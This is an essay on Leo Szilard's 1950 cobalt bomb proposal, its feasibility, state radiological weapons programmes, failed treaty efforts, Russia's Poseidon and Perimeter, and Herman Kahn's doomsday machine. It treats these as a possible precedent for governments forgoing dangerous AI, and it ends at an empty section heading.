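# Szilard's Cobalt Bomb as a Precedent for States Forgoing Catastrophic Capabilities

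## What Szilard described in 1950 and whether it could work

The cobalt bomb is a hypothetical nuclear weapon that would spread long-lasting radioactivity over a wide area, or in its extreme form over the whole Earth. The physicist Leo Szilard described it on American radio in February 1950, and there is no public evidence that any state has built one since. This could be a precedent for governments forgoing the most dangerous kinds of artificial intelligence, but only if a government could have built the bomb.

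Szilard (1898–1964) was a Hungarian-born scientist best known for his work in nuclear physics. He was among the first to find that splitting uranium gives off neutrons, the uncharged particles that make a chain reaction possible, and in 1939 he helped persuade the American government to take up atomic energy. In 1945 he opposed dropping the bomb on Japan, and he spent much of the rest of his life arguing for international control of nuclear weapons. By 1950 he was a professor of biophysics at the University of Chicago.

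### The broadcast of 26 February 1950

Early in 1950 President Truman ordered full-speed work on the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light elements and needs an ordinary atomic bomb to set it off. A few weeks later four scientists discussed the order on the University of Chicago Round Table, an unscripted NBC radio programme. The university sold the transcript as *The Facts about the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), by Bethe, Brown and colleagues. Harrison Brown, a Chicago chemist, asked most of the questions. Hans Bethe had directed theoretical physics at the wartime weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and Frederick Seitz, a physicist at the University of Illinois, had contributed to the plutonium project. Szilard, the fourth scientist, had suggested the topic. He said the president had announced hydrogen bombs without explaining what they meant.

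Nobody had such a bomb yet. Bethe told listeners that no one had settled how to make one and they should expect the work to take several years.

About halfway through the discussion, the panel had been talking about moving tens of millions of people out of the cities to protect them from blast. Brown asked whether that would help if an enemy used hydrogen bombs for their radioactivity instead. Szilard said it would not help at all. Bethe then said that neutrons from any hydrogen bomb escape into the air and make carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that lasts for thousands of years, and that enough bombs might make life impossible.

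Szilard agreed, but thought that this would take a very large number of ordinary bombs. He was thinking of a bomb with an element added on purpose, since most natural elements become radioactive when they absorb neutrons. He had done a calculation for a radioactive element that lives for five years, drifts through the air and slowly settles over the whole Earth as dust. About fifty tons of neutrons would be "plenty to kill everybody", and producing them would take about five hundred tons of heavy hydrogen, the bomb's fuel. Brown compared the dust to that from the eruption of Krakatoa, which circled the globe for months and years, and Szilard accepted the comparison.

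He also put the obvious objection to himself: who would want to kill everybody on earth? His answer was a story about a war. After ten years of fighting, the United States is on the point of winning, and the Russians announce that if the Americans invade Europe or drop ordinary atomic bombs, they will detonate their hydrogen bombs and kill everyone. Szilard did not think the United States could go forward against that. Either country, armed this way, would be invincible. Brown wondered whether any nation would really rather kill everyone than lose. Szilard did not know, but he thought both might threaten it, and asked who would take the risk of ignoring the threat. (Strategists later gave the name doomsday machine to a device of this kind.)

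Brown asked whether a country could kill only its enemy's population by using a shorter-lived radioactive material. Szilard said that would take far fewer bombs, but the material would still have to reach the target. If the bombs were too heavy to deliver, governments would be tempted to rely on the westerly winds, and nobody knew enough meteorology to say whether that would work. Brown concluded that it was easier to kill all the people in the world than just some of them, and Szilard replied that this was "definitely so."

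Nobody named cobalt on the air. The five-year element they discussed fits cobalt, but the only note on the calculation in Bethe and colleagues, initialled by Brown, describes the calculation only as elementary and based on public information. In April, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1950) reprinted the discussion with a signed footnote in which Szilard gave "radioactive cobalt" as an example. He calculated that the material, spread evenly over the Earth, would expose a person to about 10,000 roentgens (an old unit of radiation exposure) by the time it had decayed. He assumed that 1,000 roentgens would be lethal if received quickly, and that the lethal dose would be higher if spread over years. He also conceded that much of the heavy hydrogen might fail to burn. Even if 10,000 tons of it were needed, he wrote, a country like the United States could accumulate that much in ten years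 without appreciable strain, although some of the added elements might run short.

### A warning, and how people took it

Szilard publicised the cobalt bomb to point out what would soon be possible in principle, as Sublette (1998) correctly says in *Types of Nuclear Weapons*. On the air, he used the idea to argue that the country had "leaped before we thought" in deciding to make hydrogen bombs at all. Some later accounts wrongly say he proposed the weapon. HDIAC's *Understanding the Effects of ERWs and Salted Devices*, an article from a US defence information centre, explicitly says he did.

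The New York Times ran the headline "Ending of All Life by Hydrogen Bomb Held a Possibility", which was on the front page according to Portside's *This Week in People's History, Feb 26-Mar 4, 2025* (2025). Time credited the "chiller" to Brown and reported that many responsible scientists now feared public hysteria.

On 1 March, David Lilienthal, who had just retired as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, attacked all four speakers. He called such people "oracles of annihilation" and complained that they had given the Russians ideas they might not yet have had. In a reply that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also printed, Szilard said that neither the president nor the Commission had told Americans what the decision involved. He saw no use in scaring people for its own sake, but said that if the house really was on fire, he was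 against keeping it secret for fear of frightening the occupants. He also thought the physics left little to keep secret, because a country that could detonate practically unlimited heavy hydrogen could "automatically" release huge amounts of radioactivity as well.

Robert Bacher, a Caltech physicist, made the more careful complaint. According to *The Hell Bomb*, he had been the first scientific member of the Atomic Energy Commission and one of the main architects of the atomic bomb. In a talk in Los Angeles that March, he regretted that eminent scientists were encouraging prophecies of doom, and he also attacked the belief that secrecy brings security. In *The Hydrogen Bomb*, Bacher (1950) suspected that the frightening statements were meant to scare citizens enough that they would somehow put an end to war. He thought scaring people would only spoil their judgement. He wrote that exploding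 500 tons of heavy hydrogen was not impossible as far as anyone could say, but was "stretching probability a long way". He doubted that anyone would do it, but he found no error in the physics.

### Why cobalt

Natural cobalt consists entirely of cobalt-59, which is stable. When a cobalt-59 nucleus captures a neutron, it becomes cobalt-60, which is unstable and eventually turns into nickel, giving off gamma rays, a penetrating radiation similar to X-rays. A hydrogen bomb releases enormous numbers of neutrons. If these strike cobalt, they turn some of it into cobalt-60, which the explosion vaporises and scatters, and which then settles to the ground as radioactive fallout. A bomb with an element added for this purpose is called a salted bomb.

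The choice of element depends on half-life, the time it takes half of a radioactive substance to decay. A substance with a half-life of days radiates intensely, but most of it would decay before the winds had carried it round the world, and people could wait out the rest in a shelter. Bethe's carbon-14 lasts so long that, atom for atom, it decays about a thousand times more slowly than cobalt-60 and so radiates far more weakly. Cobalt-60, with a half-life of 5.27 years, decays fast enough to radiate strongly but too slowly for people to wait it out in a shelter. Sublette puts worldwide dispersal at many months to a few years. More than three quarters of the cobalt-60 would remain after two years, and about a quarter after ten.

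Ordinary hydrogen bombs also produce heavy fallout, because most designs split uranium and the fragments (fission products) are radioactive. Sublette compares the gamma radiation from the two kinds of fallout for bombs of equal size, and finds that the ordinary bomb's is more dangerous for the first few months and the cobalt bomb's is more dangerous later. The fission products are about 15,000 times stronger than cobalt-60 at one hour, 35 times stronger at one week and 5 times stronger at one month. The two are equal at about six months. The fission products then fade faster, so cobalt-60 is 8 times stronger at one year and 150 times stronger at five years. After about 75 years, the longest-lived fission products are again stronger than the cobalt-60.

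### The quantities

If cobalt atoms captured all of Szilard's fifty tons of neutrons, they would form about 3,000 tons of cobalt-60, since each atom captures one neutron and weighs about sixty times as much. Spread evenly over the Earth's surface of about 510 million square kilometres, that would come to roughly 6 grams per square kilometre, a lump of metal smaller than a cubic centimetre.

It is frightening that so little material could kill, but the dose exceeds a lethal one by less than it seems. A person would receive Szilard's 10,000 roentgens over the whole life of the material, and only by standing in the open the entire time. Only about 1,200 would arrive in the first year, or between three and four a day. Szilard himself said that 1,000 roentgens kills when received quickly and that a slow dose has to be larger. Anything that cut the exposure tenfold would therefore leave survivors,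 and several things would reduce it.

One weak point is the assumption that the added element would capture every neutron. The bomb's own material would absorb some, and others would escape. Bacher pointed out that nitrogen captures many of the neutrons released in air, forming carbon-14, and that the sea absorbs nearly all of those released under water. Unburnt fuel makes the problem worse. Szilard allowed for twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as his basic figure and accepted that the amount of the added element would have to increase in proportion. For cobalt, that means roughly 60,000 tons.

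The fallout would also have to spread evenly, but rain washes it down in patches, and the heavier debris lands near the explosion. Even if it did spread evenly, about 71 per cent would fall on the oceans, where water absorbs gamma rays quickly. On land, people indoors would receive a lower dose than people outside, and they could scrape or wash the dust off the places that mattered most to them. The contamination would also be hard to aim. Geist (2016), in *Would Russia's undersea "doomsday drone" carry a cobalt bomb?*, judges that using cobalt to force an enemy off territory would be "forbiddingly difficult", because nobody can predict well where the material will end up. Szilard had said much the same about the westerly winds.

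### Was it within reach?

James Arnold, also at the University of Chicago, worked through the idea in 1950 and reached a conclusion between Szilard's and his critics'. A newspaper item, *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*, reports him saying that it might be possible to build a hydrogen bomb that came close to killing everyone, at a minimum cost of between 4 and 40 billion dollars and over perhaps five or ten years. For comparison, Szilard had guessed on the air that general American defence spending would soon reach 25 billion dollars a year. Arnold thought cobalt was the only practical element. He doubted that the weapon could kill every human, and he saw no "immediate danger" of anyone trying to build it because the burden was so great. He still found it ominous that the technology of the day could come so close.

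Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risks, revisited the numbers in an online comment in October 2009. He estimated that the bomb would require many thousands of tons of metal and an explosion of at least 960 megatons, which he called "very, very impractical", but he did not show his calculations. One megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. The largest explosion humans have ever set off, the Soviet test of October 1961, released 50 megatons according to Sublette, so Sandberg's minimum is about nineteen times as large.

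His figure for the metal fits the 3,000 tons above, but the yield looks too low. Burning heavy hydrogen releases roughly 7 to 22 million electronvolts per neutron, depending on how completely the fuel burns, so producing fifty tons of neutrons would release about 8,000 to 25,000 megatons. The bomb Bethe described on the air, a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would yield about 20 megatons. Szilard had told listeners that his scheme would not take a very large number of bombs, but it would need between 400 and 1,250 of that size.

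Sandberg also suggested that Szilard may have deliberately chosen an example nobody would ever build, knowing that insiders could not refute it without revealing how many neutrons a hydrogen bomb gives off. The idea is appealing, but there is little evidence for it. Sandberg placed the broadcast before the official announcement of the hydrogen bomb, but Brown opened the programme by referring to Truman's order. Bacher challenged the 500 tons in print within three months without giving away any secrets. Szilard also added a footnote arguing that twenty times the fuel would be affordable, which he had no need to do if he thought his example was safely impossible, unless the footnote was a bluff too.

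Whether the weapon is impractical depends on its purpose. Aircraft could not feasibly carry hundreds of huge bombs wrapped in thousands of tons of metal, but Szilard's threat did not require them to. The bombs could be detonated in the country that built them, since the dust would circle the globe, and Brown had already allowed for a series of smaller explosions in place of a single large one.

Szilard's weapon was out of reach in February 1950 because nobody could yet build a hydrogen bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) dates the decisive work on the successful American design, by the physicist Edward Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, to the spring of 1951. The first full test followed in the autumn of 1952, at 10.4 megatons. By 1961 the Soviet Union had exploded its 50-megaton bomb, from a design that Sublette rates at 100 megatons or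 more. The principle behind it sets virtually no upper limit on size. From then on, and probably some years earlier, either superpower could have made salted bombs that left large areas dangerous for years. Building enough of them to cover the planet would have been a ruinous but conceivable national project lasting a decade. Nobody has shown that even this would have killed everyone, and the uneven fallout, the oceans and the thin margin in Szilard's own dose figure suggest that it would not.

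## What governments did with cobalt and other radiological weapons

By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could both have made salted bombs. Whether either did is hard to say, because such programmes were secret and the answer depends on whether one counts paper studies, tests, deployment with armed forces, or only production on a scale that threatens everyone. At least four governments worked on radiological weapons of some kind, and at least three tested them. There is no evidence that any state deployed one, and nothing public suggests that any state began building an arsenal of the size Szilard described.

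Most of this history concerns weapons that scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. *Death Dust*, by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, defines radiological weapons this way but makes an exception to discuss salted bombs. Radiological weapons programmes therefore give only indirect evidence about cobalt bombs, by showing how much armed forces wanted contamination as a weapon and how far they went to get it.

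### The programmes

The idea of radiological weapons is older than the atomic bomb. In its 1995 final report, the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) traced it to a National Academy of Sciences report of May 1941. The Academy's list of military uses for atomic energy began with radioactive material that aircraft would scatter over enemy territory. In 1943, when nobody knew whether the atomic bomb would be ready in time, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi discussed poisoning the German food supply, probably with strontium. Oppenheimer thought it impractical unless they could "poison food sufficient to kill a half a million men".

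Interest in radiological weapons revived in 1946, after an underwater nuclear test contaminated a fleet of Navy ships. Between 1949 and 1952 the Army's Chemical Corps carried out sixty-five field tests at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert. It released about 13,000 curies of radioactive tantalum as dust, small particles and pellets. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.) According to GAO, the congressional audit office, the aim was to develop a radioactive munition that aircraft could drop.

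These tests were small. All the tantalum the Corps released had about the same activity as twelve grams of cobalt-60, while Szilard's scheme needed some 3,000 tons. Even a weapon meant to make ground temporarily uninhabitable would have needed millions of curies per square mile, according to ACHRE. The Corps planned a 100,000-curie test for 1953 and larger ones after that. The government cancelled the whole test programme that year, as military budgets shrank, though defensive research continued.

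The Soviet programme began in 1947 and lasted about a decade. It also got as far as testing prototypes, and American intelligence did not know about it. Potter and colleagues add that some members of the testing programme advised on *Silver Dust*, a 1953 film about Americans testing radioactive bombs on civilians. In an interview with Kaplan, in *Death Dust*, three of these researchers said that the programme's senior advocates were gone by 1958 and that the work then faded.

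*A weapon too far* (King, 2022) describes how Britain explored radiological weapons from 1940 to 1955. Officials in the wartime atomic project were attracted by how slowly radiation kills. They reasoned that contamination could empty an industrial centre while giving the inhabitants time to leave. Potter and colleagues judge that British interest effectively ended with the country's first nuclear test in October 1952, although scientists went on discussing the idea.

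Iraq tested three prototype radiological devices in the mid-1980s, and UN inspectors learned of them after the Gulf War. The evidence that Egypt pursued radiological weapons in the early 1960s is much weaker. It rests largely on Israeli claims and the testimony of Otto Joklik, a self-proclaimed arms merchant who was probably an Israeli intelligence asset. According to Swiss investigators' files, Joklik had worked on an Egyptian project to make radiological artillery shells, but American intelligence was sceptical of his account.

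None of these programmes sought the kind of material Szilard had in mind. Potter and colleagues put the useful half-life for military missions, such as keeping an enemy out of an area, at between several weeks and about a year, while cobalt-60 has a half-life of more than five years.

Secrecy limits what anyone can conclude from this record. The public knew little about the American tests until 1993, even though they took place in the open air and officials worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters would stumble on the site. American intelligence missed both Iraq's tests and the Soviet programme. King leaves the cobalt bomb out of his history and notes that the British authorities had recently withdrawn hundreds of files on atomic matters from the National Archives, including some that covered the bomb. A state could have designed a salted bomb, or even built a few, without the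 public knowing. Szilard's weapon would be much harder to hide because of its size.

### Three mistaken or doubtful cases

On 14 September 1957, in the first round of a test series called Operation Antler, Britain exploded an atomic bomb containing cobalt pellets at Maralinga, in the South Australian desert. The designers included the cobalt to help measure the bomb's yield, not to increase its fallout. Neutrons from the explosion would turn some of the cobalt into cobalt-60, and the amount that scientists found afterwards would help them estimate the yield. The explosion left some cobalt-60 behind. The British regarded the experiment as a failure and did not repeat it.

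In March 1971, Soviet engineers set off three buried nuclear devices together in the civilian "Taiga" test, a trial for a canal between the Pechora and Kama river basins. The devices drew most of their energy from fusion, so they produced many neutrons and relatively little of the usual fission debris. The neutrons produced cobalt-60 in the steel around the devices. In 2011, after more than seven half-lives, only about half a per cent of that cobalt-60 remained, yet it still accounted for about half of the gamma dose at the site. A forest has grown back around the lake left by the explosions. Taiga shows that a nuclear explosion can contaminate a place with cobalt-60 for decades even when nobody intends it to.

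No good source supports a third story, the often-repeated rumour that the US Air Force asked for salted weapons. The documented history of radiological weapons suggests otherwise. ACHRE found that by 1953 only the Chemical Corps still had a strong interest in them, and Potter and colleagues write that advocates of the weapons never won broad support among the military services. This does not disprove the story, since a request for a salted hydrogen bomb would have belonged to the nuclear weapons programme, which had its own secrets.

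### The treaty that nobody concluded

Diplomats have tried for decades to ban radiological weapons, and at least once their discussions included salted bombs. In 1969, after Malta raised the subject, the UN General Assembly invited the disarmament conference in Geneva to consider radiological warfare and nuclear weapons with enhanced radioactive effects, a description that fits a cobalt bomb. The Netherlands submitted working papers the following year. According to Zaleski (2011), in *New Types and Systems of WMD*, the conference endorsed their conclusion that radiological warfare did not seem to have much practical significance, or much significance for arms control.

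The United States returned to the subject in 1976 because radioactive material was accumulating at reactors and other facilities around the world. It began talks with the Soviet Union in 1977, and on 10 July 1979 the two countries presented a joint draft in Geneva, which the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Fortieth Meeting* (1979) describes. Under it, states would have promised not to develop, produce, stockpile, possess or use radiological weapons. The American delegate, Adrian Fisher, gave the example of spreading spent reactor fuel over an area to make it impassable.

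Both delegates said that the draft did not cover nuclear explosive devices. The Soviet delegate, Viktor Issraelyan, added that it also did not cover the radioactive material produced when such devices explode. The treaty would therefore not have applied to the cobalt bomb or any other nuclear weapon.

States did not agree even on this narrow ban, which the two governments proposed after both had tested such weapons. Sweden also wanted to prohibit attacks on civilian nuclear plants, an issue that became more pressing when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981. Other governments thought this addition would prolong the talks. According to an article for the European Leadership Network, secrecy was another obstacle, because the weapons programmes were classified and many delegations did not know how far they had gone. Those delegations seem to have given the treaty a low priority.

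By 1992 negotiators had an advanced draft but still disagreed about its scope and about what a radiological weapon was. Their committee lapsed at the end of that year's session. The conference had not revived it by 2011, when Zaleski, a former UN disarmament official, looked back on years of "negotiating a ban on non-existing weapons". Germany had suggested reopening the subject in 2002 out of concern about terrorists' "dirty bombs", but nothing followed.

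The United States tried again in 2023, when it sponsored the UN General Assembly resolution *Radiological weapons* (2023). The resolution called on states not to use, develop, produce or stockpile these weapons, and urged the Geneva conference to start negotiating a binding ban on their use. The General Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 4, with 13 abstentions.

Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Iran and Syria had voted against the draft in committee, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Chair, Concluding Session, Says World without Bedrock Treaties Banning Weapons*. Iran wanted the future treaty to ban development, production and stockpiling as well as use. Russia objected that the Americans were using the Assembly to impose a disputed initiative on the Geneva conference. The resolution describes radiological weapons as "distinct and separate from nuclear" weapons, so a treaty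 that followed this wording would probably leave out salted bombs, as the 1979 draft did.

### Poseidon

Russia's Poseidon is the most serious challenge to the claim that states have forgone salted bombs. It is a nuclear-powered underwater drone designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean to an enemy's coast. The public first heard of it in 2015, when a page leaked from an apparent design for a weapon called Status-6. The page described a warhead of many tens of megatons that would create "wide areas of radioactive contamination", unusable for military, economic or other activity for a long time. *Rossiiskaya Gazeta*, a Russian government newspaper, speculated that the warhead would be a cobalt bomb.

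Other writers have repeated this claim, often with due caution. The European Leadership Network article describes a warhead in a cobalt shell as "reportedly" planned. Nobody outside the programme has shown what the warhead contains. The leaked page's wording would also fit an ordinary hydrogen bomb of that size, which would badly contaminate a coastline too, although the worst of the radiation would fade sooner. Geist's doubts about aiming such fallout suggest that a cobalt warhead would be a poor choice, but governments sometimes make poor choices, and a weapon meant mainly to frighten does not need to be accurate.

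It is now hard to believe that the whole project was disinformation, though for some years that was reasonable to suspect. President Putin announced a successful test on 29 October 2025, and a few days later Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine designed to carry the weapon. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, August 2026) reported that the submarine was undergoing trials in the White Sea. *Rusko testuje ponorku Chabarovsk. Na palube má niesť šesť jadrových torpéd* (Noviny.sk, 2026) reports that it can hold up to six of the torpedoes, and cites Western analysts who think Russia probably exaggerates what Poseidon can do.

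Testing was still going on in late October 2026. Russian experts expect the navy to receive the submarine within a year or two and the first Poseidons to go on combat duty before 2030, according to *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). One of the experts, Dmitry Boltenkov, said the weapon was meant for retaliation and would destroy an opponent's coast and send a tsunami over it.

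If the warhead does turn out to contain cobalt, Russia will have built a salted bomb, and the broad claim that no state ever has will be false. But the bomb would still be far smaller than Szilard's. Even if each of the *Khabarovsk*'s six torpedoes carried 100 megatons, a generous reading of the leaked page, together they would release 600 megatons, less than a tenth of the minimum for Szilard's scheme.

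### Perimeter

Szilard's story involved a weapon that could kill everyone and a government that would set it off. The Soviet Union built something close to an assurance of the second with its Perimeter system, which was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the Soviet leadership. Perimeter, which Westerners often call Dead Hand, entered service in 1985.

In the usual account, leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. It would then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions and check whether it was still in contact with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority to retaliate would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces.

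The system's existence is well established. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, made it widely known in 1993, and the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in 2011 that it was still on duty. It is less certain how automatic the system is. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on it, said that the Soviet authorities had considered and rejected a version with no humans in it. Some other accounts describe it as able to act alone, and outsiders cannot check how it works today.

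Nothing connects Perimeter to cobalt. The 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove* combines the two ideas in a Soviet machine that automatically detonates cobalt-salted bombs if anyone attacks. Perimeter would fire ordinary nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union had built for other reasons, and as far as anyone knows it left the final decision to people in a bunker. The Soviet government also kept Perimeter secret for years, whereas Szilard's threat could work only if the enemy knew about it.

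## Why no state is known to have built the bomb

States leave most conceivable weapons unbuilt, usually for mundane reasons. The cobalt bomb is an example of restraint motivated by danger only if it meets four conditions. First, a state must have been able to build it. Second, someone with influence over a government must have had a reason to want it. Third, the government must have decided against it, because not building a weapon that nobody proposed is not restraint. Fourth, the weapon's danger or wrongness must have contributed to that decision.

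The bomb was roughly within reach by the early 1960s, though Szilard's full scheme would have been ruinously expensive. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, considered world-destroying devices in general and guessed that a well-funded project could produce something close to one by 1970 for 10 to 100 billion dollars (Kahn, 1960). He expected it to work through huge amounts of radioactivity or a major change in climate, and he doubted that it would kill groups who had prepared especially well. Soon afterwards, Time reported the physicist W. H. Clark's view that both superpowers could already build bombs of nearly this kind.

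There is much less evidence that anyone wanted a cobalt bomb, or that any government turned one down. The closest thing to an official verdict is from Sir John Cockcroft, who directed Britain's atomic research establishment at Harwell. In *Radiological Hazards*, Cockcroft (1955) called the cobalt bomb a "popular horror" and wrote that British studies had found nothing in the idea and that it "would offer no advantages to a lunatic designer." He gave no details, and he was writing to calm public alarm about fallout, so he had a motive to dismiss the bomb. Still, the passage suggests that scientists in a nuclear state considered the weapon and rejected it as useless.

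### A weapon without a mission

Cockcroft's verdict fits the utility explanation, according to which states did not build the bomb because it would not have helped them win or prevent a war.

Armed forces want weapons that act before the battle is over, and cobalt-60 acts slowly. At the daily dose in Szilard's scheme, an enemy army could go on fighting for months. A smaller number of salted bombs could make a region dangerous much faster, but it would stay dangerous for years, including to the side that wanted to occupy it. Wind might also carry the material to allies, neutrals or the attacker's own territory. A government with hydrogen bombs already had a better weapon for killing people quickly or destroying factories.

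Radiological weapons that need no nuclear explosion came closer to being useful than the cobalt bomb, and states still gave them up. Potter and colleagues find no single theory that explains why, but most of the causes they identify are ordinary. In the United States, the material was technically difficult to produce and the weapons had no compelling mission. The programme lost funding to chemical weapons, which had an established organisation behind them, and to the fast-growing nuclear arsenal. Its advocates also failed to use the Soviet threat as an argument, partly because American intelligence had missed the Soviet programme. In the Soviet Union, competition from other weapons and bureaucratic resistance were major causes, along with changing views of the threat and the departure of the main advocates. Health and safety mattered too, but less. In Britain, even the advocates came to accept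 that chemical weapons were better.

The production problem would not have applied to a cobalt bomb, because a salted bomb makes its own radioactive material when it explodes. But the lack of a mission applies even more strongly, since cobalt-60 stays radioactive too long for the tasks considered in the radiological programmes.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

Szilard's imagined Russians wanted a threat so terrible that no one would dare to attack them, and the bomb could serve that purpose even if it was useless on a battlefield. Kahn examined this use most closely, in the article already mentioned and in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), to show what was wrong with judging a deterrent only by how well it frightens the enemy.

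He asked his readers to imagine a device, costing perhaps 10 billion dollars, that could destroy all human life. Its owner buries it thousands of feet underground and links it to a computer with sensors all over the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode on American soil, the computer sets off the device.

Kahn listed six properties that a deterrent should have. It should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. He thought the doomsday machine would probably beat every existing or proposed weapon on the first five:

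- It is as frightening as anything that anyone could devise.
- It is inexorable because an enemy can hardly destroy it before it goes off, and no human being has to keep their nerve in order to fire it.
- It is persuasive because even simple-minded people can understand what it does.
- It would probably be cheap next to what the superpowers were already spending on weapons.
- It has few buttons and few parts, so its designers could see where an accident might start. Kahn thought the risk of accidental firing would still be unacceptably high, but lower than for a dispersed force of submarines, missiles and airborne bombers.

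Kahn thought the machine was not controllable enough. Any deterrent can fail, and a failure of this one "will kill too many people, and kill them too automatically." Nobody could step in to limit the damage or call it off. Kahn also considered letting the country's leaders decide instead of a computer. He thought this was still not controllable enough, because neither NATO nor the United States would spend billions of dollars to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world.

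He also described a more ambitious version that would punish lesser offences. The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. The Soviets would hurry to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would presumably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. Even if only one side had a machine, no rules could be clear enough to cover every case, and the first disagreement over their meaning would end the world.

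Kahn had worried that if he talked about the machine, some overenthusiastic colonel would formally request one. But after two years of briefings, he reported that senior officers thought it looked unprofessional and senior civilians liked it even less. The exceptions were some intellectuals, especially scientists and engineers, who were fixated on making deterrence as effective as possible. Kahn found their interest disquieting. He thought most decision makers would rather accommodate the enemy to the point of surrender, or run a large risk of surprise attack, than buy the machine.

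These briefings are the best evidence that American officials considered a doomsday weapon and recoiled from it. But the officials were not deciding on a real project, and Kahn was using the machine to make a point that depended on its being unacceptable. He mentions moral and political objections, and the repugnance that practical people feel for a device aimed at their own population, but says the superpowers would not build one mainly because both were status quo powers. The United States had a great deal to lose, and so did the Soviet Union, which also expected to gain much more without taking excessive risks.

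Norms and utility are hard to separate here, because the machine's danger is a large part of what makes it useless. A government can refuse to own a device that might kill its own people without caring about anyone else. One way to separate the two motives is to look at how the same governments treated weapons that would mostly kill foreigners, which they built by the thousands. Kahn observed that policy makers spoke as if they would rather be killed by the other side's weapons than by their own.

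If states held back mainly because they were content, a discontented state might be expected to build a doomsday machine. Kahn, thinking chiefly of China, believed this could become the most important problem within one to three decades. Wohlstetter (2010), in *Herman Kahn*, judges that China turned out better than Kahn feared, and names Iran, Pakistan and North Korea as countries that fit Kahn's description. None of them is known to have built a doomsday machine either, so contentment cannot be the whole explanation. The cost Kahn estimated would also have put off a poor country, and a few ordinary nuclear weapons deter a great deal for much less money.

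### A threat that nobody can take back

There is still a serious argument for building the machine. Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation, but once enemy bombs have destroyed a country, its leader may see no point in killing the enemy's population, since that would bring nobody back. An enemy who expects the leader to hold back may doubt the threat and attack. A machine that retaliates automatically removes this doubt because the response no longer depends on a leader's decision.

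The problem is just as difficult morally. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes situations in which a nation can prevent a terrible and unjust attack only by intending to harm innocent people in return. The intention would very likely prevent the attack and might save many lives, but acting on it if the attack came anyway would be wrong. An automatic device seems to avoid this problem because its owner makes one choice, in peacetime, when the choice seems likely to save lives, and never has to order the killing.

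The reply is that the owner has to count the cases in which deterrence fails. Kahn thought the West would reluctantly envisage one or two hundred million immediate deaths in an all-out war, while a doomsday machine would kill the three billion people then alive. Since that is fifteen to thirty times as many deaths, the machine would have to make catastrophe fifteen to thirty times less likely just to keep the expected number of deaths the same. If the yearly chance of war without it were one in 100, the yearly chance of war or malfunction with it would have to fall to between one in 1,500 and one in 3,000. This calculation also treats the end of humanity as no worse than the sum of the individual deaths.

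Such a large improvement in deterrence is hard to believe when both sides already have forces that could survive a first strike and devastate the attacker. Keeping a human in charge makes mistakes less likely to be fatal, but it removes most of the extra credibility because the owner might back down. The Soviet Union faced a version of this choice with Perimeter and seems to have judged a fully automatic system too risky.

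### What states already had

By the mid-1950s ordinary hydrogen bombs could do much of what a cobalt bomb might have done. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a bomb of about 15 megatons at Bikini. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the wartime atomic bomb project, studied the debris and found far more radioactivity than he would have expected from fusion set off by a small atomic bomb. According to Hodgson's *The Hydrogen Bomb: A Scientist's Description* (1955), Rotblat concluded that the fusion reaction had released immense numbers of neutrons, which split the atoms in an outer shell of natural uranium, and that this splitting supplied most of the bomb's power. Hodgson added that this made the radioactive hazards of such explosions comparable with those of a cobalt bomb.

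The uranium shell absorbs neutrons as Szilard's cobalt would, but it also adds to the explosion. *Re-Thinking Nuclear War* attributes around half the yield to such a shell. A designer who replaced the uranium with cobalt would therefore lose much of the blast in exchange for longer-lasting contamination.

According to American figures that Cockcroft repeats, the Bikini fallout heavily contaminated a cigar-shaped area of about 7,000 square miles. On one part of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, the dose over 36 hours came to 2,000 roentgens, and even at 160 miles it would have threatened the lives of about half the people who did not take shelter. American planners soon saw fallout as a weapon in its own right, according to *The Bravo Test and the Death and Life of the Global Ecosystem*. So they did not reject contamination itself, which they got as a by-product of bombs they wanted anyway.

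Hodgson's comparison holds much better for a region than for the planet. Cockcroft estimated that if a thousand times as many hydrogen bombs were exploded as had been by then, the worldwide fallout would give people in the open about 25 roentgens. Szilard had calculated 10,000 roentgens for his cobalt, 400 times as much. By leaving out the cobalt, states did forgo contamination that lasts for years and, on an enormous scale, a chance of killing nearly everyone.

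Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans in the early 1960s, thinks they did not really give up that second power. In *Omnicide*, he argues that the United States and Russia each have an actual doomsday machine, made up of weapons, warning systems, plans and the people who operate them. Either machine would kill mainly through nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for a decade or more, and harvests would fail worldwide. American military planners expected their war plans to kill about 600 million people, but Ellsberg says the smoke would have starved nearly all of the three billion then alive. Scientists first described this effect in 1983, so nobody had chosen it when those plans were made.

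Researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise and how severe the cooling would be. But if Ellsberg is roughly right, Kahn was wrong to write that no nation would build a doomsday machine inadvertently. The superpowers would have avoided building a cobalt bomb but unknowingly built arsenals that could cause a catastrophe on the scale Szilard described.

### Looking for a norm

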